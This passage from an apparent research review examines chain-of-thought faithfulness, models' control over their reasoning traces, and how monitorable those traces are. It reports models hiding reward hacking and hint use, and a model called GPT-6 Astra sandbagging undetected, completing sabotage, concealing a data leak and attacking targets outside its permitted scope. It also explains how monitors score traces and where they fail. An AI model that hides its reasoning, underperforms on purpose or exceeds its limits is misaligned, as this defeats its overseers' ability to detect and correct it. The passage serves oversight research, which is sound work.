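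| What the model does | Answer reward only | With the penalty | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the hint and says so | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Uses the hint silently | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Works honestly and doesn't mention the hint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Works honestly but claims to have used the hint | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |

The penalty is meant to discourage cheating, but a model that uses the hint openly would gain 0.3 points by working honestly and 0.8 by hiding its use of the hint. Turpin and colleagues warn against training on a monitor's verdicts for this reason, citing work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which enough pressure of this kind taught models to hide their reward hacking. The bonus makes open cheating the best choice, and it rewards a model that worked honestly for confessing to something it didn't do.

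Hase and Potts's training largely avoids false confessions, because a false confession would lead the simulator to mispredict the model's behaviour. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the trace produced the answer. A model might settle on the answer before writing the trace, separately register that the cue was decisive, and report this accurately. In their experiments with cues, the simulator that saw only the answers performed about the same before and after training. Hase and Potts take this as a sign that the improvement came from the traces and not from changes in the answers. One would also expect this result if training had mainly added an accurate report without changing how the model computes its answer.

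An accurate report may be enough for a monitor, but faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense also depends on whether the model used the steps in the trace. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence that defers to the cue and letting the model answer again. If the answer switched to the one the model gives without the cue, the sentence was helping to produce the original answer. If not, the sentence at best correctly described something that happened elsewhere in the model's computation.

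Rewards can also favour superficial features that tend to accompany faithfulness. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning without rewriting, the average trace grew from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, the length hardly changed and the score on untrained cues was higher (81 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent). Longer traces happened to be more predictive, so reinforcement learning favoured length, although traces could be faithful without being longer.

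### Blocking the direct route

Another approach keeps the reward the same but changes what the model can learn from it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) points out that information in a prompt can reach the answer either through the trace or directly, when the model reads the prompt while writing the answer. If a hint reaches the answer directly, it can determine the answer while the trace still looks normal.

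Their simplest method lets the model write its trace and answer as usual, but blocks the direct route from prompt to answer during the parameter update, so the answer can draw only on the trace. A second method leaves the computation intact and blocks only the learning signal along the direct route, so success never strengthens that route. They also tried computing the update from the trace's positions alone, and disturbing the model's internal representation of the prompt so that the answer couldn't rely on it.

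Jia and colleagues used these methods on small models in three settings. In the first, arithmetic questions came with a professor's guess that was right three times out of four. In the second, models repaired faulty code and could cheat by writing a table of the expected test results while their traces described a real search for the bug. In the third, a model was trained on mathematics problems without hints and then tested on problems with wrong ones. They report that the traces disclosed shortcuts and cheating more openly, and that in some settings wrong hints misled the models less. The last finding is encouraging because training a model to disclose a cue doesn't by itself make it rely on the cue less.

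Their main measure estimates how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each position in the text, then calculates how much of that sensitivity belongs to the prompt:

dependence on the prompt = sensitivity to the prompt / sensitivity to the prompt, trace and answer

Jia and colleagues tested this measure by comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B disclosed the hint's influence in 89 per cent of cases and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54 per cent, and the measure correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as less dependent on the prompt. This is a weak check, because a random ranking of two models would be right half the time. One of their other measures ranked the two models in the wrong order. Training that blocks the direct route will tend to lower a measure of that route, so disclosure in the traces is better evidence that the training worked.

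Even when information passes through the trace, a reader may not recognise it. In Zaman and Srivastava's transplant experiment, traces that never mentioned a hint still carried its influence to the answer. A model that can only use a hint through its trace might learn to write steps that favour the hinted option without mentioning the hint. The trace would then produce the answer but mislead a monitor about the reason.

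### Which goals the training studies measured

Training can affect faithfulness and accuracy differently. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that rewards for the two conflicted. Training on data from the same domain as the test raised accuracy on FOLIO by 5.7 per cent but did not necessarily make the traces more faithful. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a gain in faithfulness, and the same caution applies to compliance.

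None of the training studies measured both control and faithfulness. Most tested some form of generalisation, usually whether the effect of training carried over to new cues or instructions. Cao and colleagues tested whether a way of reasoning helped on new kinds of problem, which is closer to the kind of generalisation the common-root argument depends on.

| Study | Control | Faithfulness | Generalisation |
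|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Format of the answer | No | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | Format of the trace | No | No |
| Yakovleva and colleagues | Instructions about the trace | No | New kinds of instruction |
| Puerto and colleagues | Format of the trace and answer, privacy | No | New format instructions, privacy |
| Cao and colleagues | No | No | Other puzzles, problems in ordinary language |
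| Turpin and colleagues | No | Admitting the influence of cues | New cues |
| Hase and Potts | No | Predicting answers from traces | New cues and datasets |
| Jia and colleagues | No | Dependence on the trace, openness about shortcuts | Wrong hints after training without hints |
| *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* | No | Yes | Training data from the test's domain compared with other data |

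## Comparisons across models and developers' reports

The training studies do not show whether a model that gains control over its trace writes a less informative one. If traces are informative because models have little control over them, it should. More direct evidence comes from comparisons between existing models and from developers' reports on successive versions of their own models. Both usually measure monitorability instead of faithfulness.

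### How monitorability is scored

Many of these studies use a set of tests by Guan and colleagues (2025). OpenAI describes the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with that model. In each test, one model does a task, a second model (the monitor) answers a question about what the first one did, and a grader supplies the correct answer.

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
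|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change influenced the answer | A science question with a hint |
| Process | Which steps the model took | A physics problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a certain property | Whether the model admits that a chart is missing from the question |

The usual score, g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged. It is the square of the score that Hase and Potts used for their simulator.

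Suppose a hint changed 100 answers and made no difference to another 100. A monitor that flags 60 of the changed answers and 10 of the unchanged ones scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. One that flags half the traces at random scores about 0.25.

A trace can get a high monitorability score without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the monitor only has to draw the right conclusion from it, whether or not the trace produced the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) treats monitorability as depending on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change in the traces.

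Monitorability and reliance on the trace can also change separately during training. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with reinforcement learning and tracked their monitorability using g-mean². Higher monitorability was associated with more attention to the prompt, but often with less attention from the answer to the trace. Attention is only a rough sign of dependence, but the traces seem to have become better evidence of a hint's influence without the answers relying on them more.

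Another problem with intervention tests is that a model that picks the hinted option might have picked it anyway, as *Learning to Be Monitored* points out. To correct for this, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of hint-matching answers that the monitor flags by the share that the hint caused, and caps the result at 1. If a model chooses an option 60 per cent of the time with a hint and 20 per cent without it, the hint caused about two thirds of the matching answers. A monitor that flags half of the matching answers then scores 0.75. But a monitor that flags two thirds of them at random gets a perfect score, so this correction doesn't test whether the monitor flags the answers that the hint caused.

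### Twelve models

Van Deventer and colleagues compared how well twelve models could control their reasoning traces, and also measured the models' monitorability. Models that were better at adding to a trace or changing its style tended to be worse at leaving things out. In the four models they studied most closely, more than 63 per cent of the traces that scored below half marks broke the instruction with their first token.

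The table shows their average scores for the six adding and restyling tasks and for the two omission tasks. The last two columns give monitorability on science questions with hints and on physics problems. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Adding and restyling | Leaving out | Monitorability (hints) | Monitorability (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
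| GLM-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
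| MiniMax-M3 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

A model can have a lot of control over its reasoning and still be monitorable. GLM-5.2 had the most control overall, yet it was more monitorable than most of the other models when given hints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had much less control and the lowest monitorability score.

On the physics problems, control over each of the adding and restyling tasks correlated with higher monitorability (0.29 to 0.74), while control over omitting words and avoiding the first person correlated with lower monitorability (−0.55 and −0.37). The test with hints showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.43 for adding and restyling and −0.35 and −0.13 for the two omission tasks. This roughly fits the idea that the danger to monitoring comes from control over what a trace leaves out. The other four tests don't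 show the same split. In one, where the prompt suggests a wrong moral judgement, all eight kinds of control correlated with higher monitorability.

Even the clearest of these results is weak. The physics scores all lie between 0.87 and 0.96, and many have standard errors of 0.03 or more, so much of the ranking could be due to noise. If the twelve models were a random sample, a correlation of −0.55 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to +0.04. Van Deventer and colleagues plot 95 per cent intervals for their correlations, but these treat the twelve models as fixed and reflect only noise in the tests. Eight tasks and six tests also give 48 correlations, of which two or three would look significant by chance.

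The test with hints separates the models better, but its result depends heavily on two of them. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B almost never left out a word when asked to, and they had the two highest monitorability scores. Without them, the correlation between word omission and monitorability goes from −0.35 to about zero. They are successive versions from one developer, so they probably should not count as two independent pieces of evidence.

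Three of the remaining tests are even less informative. No model scored above 0.22 on the moral judgement test, and none scored below 0.87 on a test that combined general advice requests with facts about the user. Some scores on a test of deliberate underperformance had standard errors of about 0.4. Van Deventer and colleagues call their correlations descriptive, and they did not test whether models could hide anything on purpose.

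They also cite a study by Haskins and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to such a test. It trained models on documents about monitoring and found that control over the trace predicted how much the models then obscured their reasoning. This was true of control over how sentences begin, but not of control over letter case. An ability that looks harmless in the comparison of twelve models may therefore still be a warning sign.

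Changing a single model avoids some of the problems of comparing models from different developers. Xiong and colleagues trained their models on mathematics, code and science, with or without examples that reward following instructions. The table gives the highest average g-mean² that each model reached.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Without instruction following | 0.54 | 0.42 |
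| Instruction following mixed in | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Instruction following added afterwards | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Training models to be more obedient therefore didn't make them harder to monitor, and may have made them easier to monitor. The last row is less comparable because those models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. More importantly, Xiong and colleagues tested instruction-following with ordinary benchmarks, which score the answer. Kwon and colleagues found that a model can follow an instruction in its answer but ignore it in its trace, so these models may have gained little control over their traces.

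### How often models disclose hints

The best-known figures on disclosure come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and measured how often models acknowledged a hint that had influenced their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

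Later figures are higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six categories of hint. Disclosure, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference between models, and disclosure had no consistent relation with the length of the trace.

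DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent, but the higher rates in Young's study are not good evidence that models became this much more open in a year. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made them easier to notice and mention, and the version of the model may have changed. He also suggests that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, but this is harder to reconcile with his prompt, which told the judge to look for reasoning that depended on the hint and not to count a mere mention.

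The choice of judge greatly affects the measured disclosure rate. Young's other method, which accepted any trace that matched certain phrases and sent the rest to three judge models, gave an average of 82.6 per cent. The hint about a professor's opinion was the most disclosed under one method, at 97.3 per cent, and the second least disclosed under the other, at 53.9 per cent. This may be because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for their answer.

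Three models appear in both Young's study and the comparison by Van Deventer and colleagues, though possibly in different versions of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Disclosure (Claude as judge) | Disclosure (phrases, then three judges) | Monitorability (hints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 0.91 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the most open of the three models by the first measure but the hardest to monitor by the last. The measures needn't agree, since monitorability also takes false alarms into account. But a ranking of models by openness clearly depends on the measure, which is another reason to be cautious about correlations across twelve models.

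Young also searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93 and 0 per cent. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in the answer. The difference may instead be due to the prompt, which told models to select exactly one option, since a short answer has little room for anything else. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

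### What developers report

Developers can test models and training runs that outsiders cannot, but they also choose what to test and publish. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method in which a language model scores existing traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The method needs no planted hints. Several leading models scored well on both measures.

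Models can produce legible traces with full coverage and still have low rates of disclosure. If a model takes option C from the metadata and then writes a clear and complete argument for C, the trace meets both criteria but omits why the model chose C. Emmons and colleagues recommend measuring legibility and coverage to track how design changes affect traces, alongside stress tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

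*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the tests by Guan and colleagues to DiffusionGemma, a relative of Google's Gemma that refines many tokens together instead of writing them strictly in order. Its monitorability was similar to Gemma's, although its traces were shorter, which would normally lower the score. It never misbehaved on the one public test for misbehaviour, so the results don't show whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

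OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are the most relevant to the dispute about control. The company had earlier published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model has more control over its trace and is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Longer traces are harder to control, so the system card compares traces of similar length. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. Control increased for all eight types of instruction, which include avoiding certain words as well as adding them. Across the twelve models, those better at adding words tended to be worse at leaving them out, but OpenAI's successive models improved at both.

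In one example, Astra was asked which official had been known as the "masked man on the white horse" and instructed to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer was correct. The trace followed the instruction completely and contained no information about how the model reached the answer. However, the question only required recalling a fact, so the model had little need for a trace.

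OpenAI also found that monitors reading only the trace did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Much of the gap came from short or empty traces, and it narrowed with longer ones. Comparing traces of equal length understates the practical difference, because Astra usually writes shorter traces. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

On two tests, Astra was less monitorable even when its traces were long. One of these tests adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like independent grounds for them. However, Astra acknowledged the added information in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so on this test a monitor could get information from the answer that was missing from the trace.

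Monitors that saw only actions and outputs generally did better with Astra, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures and tried to hide the leak, but Astra was easier to catch because it hid the leak less skilfully.

The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being compared. It may be better at interpreting traces like its own, which would exaggerate Astra's disadvantage. Such a bias probably can't explain the whole result, because no monitor could get information from an empty trace.

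Control rose and monitorability fell between these two models, as the argument for weak control predicts, but the extra control may not have caused the decline. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and that its growing control was correlated with this ability. The ability could explain both changes, because a model that needs its trace less can leave more out of it and has more freedom to write something else there. The ordinary monitorability tests also included no instruction to hide anything, so Astra's short traces needn't be a deliberate use of control.

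OpenAI separately tested whether Astra could evade monitoring when told to. Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect this, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. A sensitive monitor with access to the whole record, including actions, caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. This supports Korbak and colleagues' view that models are easier to monitor when they have to reason in writing, but Astra has to do so for fewer tasks than earlier models did.

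### Training pressure on traces

One possible cause of uninformative traces is the automated grader, a language model that reads a transcript during reinforcement learning and helps set the reward. If the grader sees the trace, training can favour traces that look good. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure of this kind affected Astra. It reports that Astra's control grew more during reinforcement learning than earlier models' did, and is still investigating why.

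OpenAI has also disclosed that graders saw the reasoning traces during some training of its recent models. It calls this accidental, which implies that it normally intends to keep traces from graders. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Redwood Research is a separate organisation, but OpenAI supplied the evidence it reviewed.

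### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

The system card includes results from two outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where it appeared to have internet access. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra always considered in its trace what the exercise permitted, but still often attacked targets outside those limits. When nobody had told Astra to hide anything, its trace often showed that it had considered the limits before breaking them.

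According to OpenAI, the institute's results also suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without a trace may have grown about tenfold. This is consistent with the company's own finding that Astra relies less on its trace.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's traces included references to possibly being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra rarely misbehaved, but because its traces showed that it often recognised the tests, Apollo did not take this as substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is. Apollo did not have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it could not compare them with Astra's.
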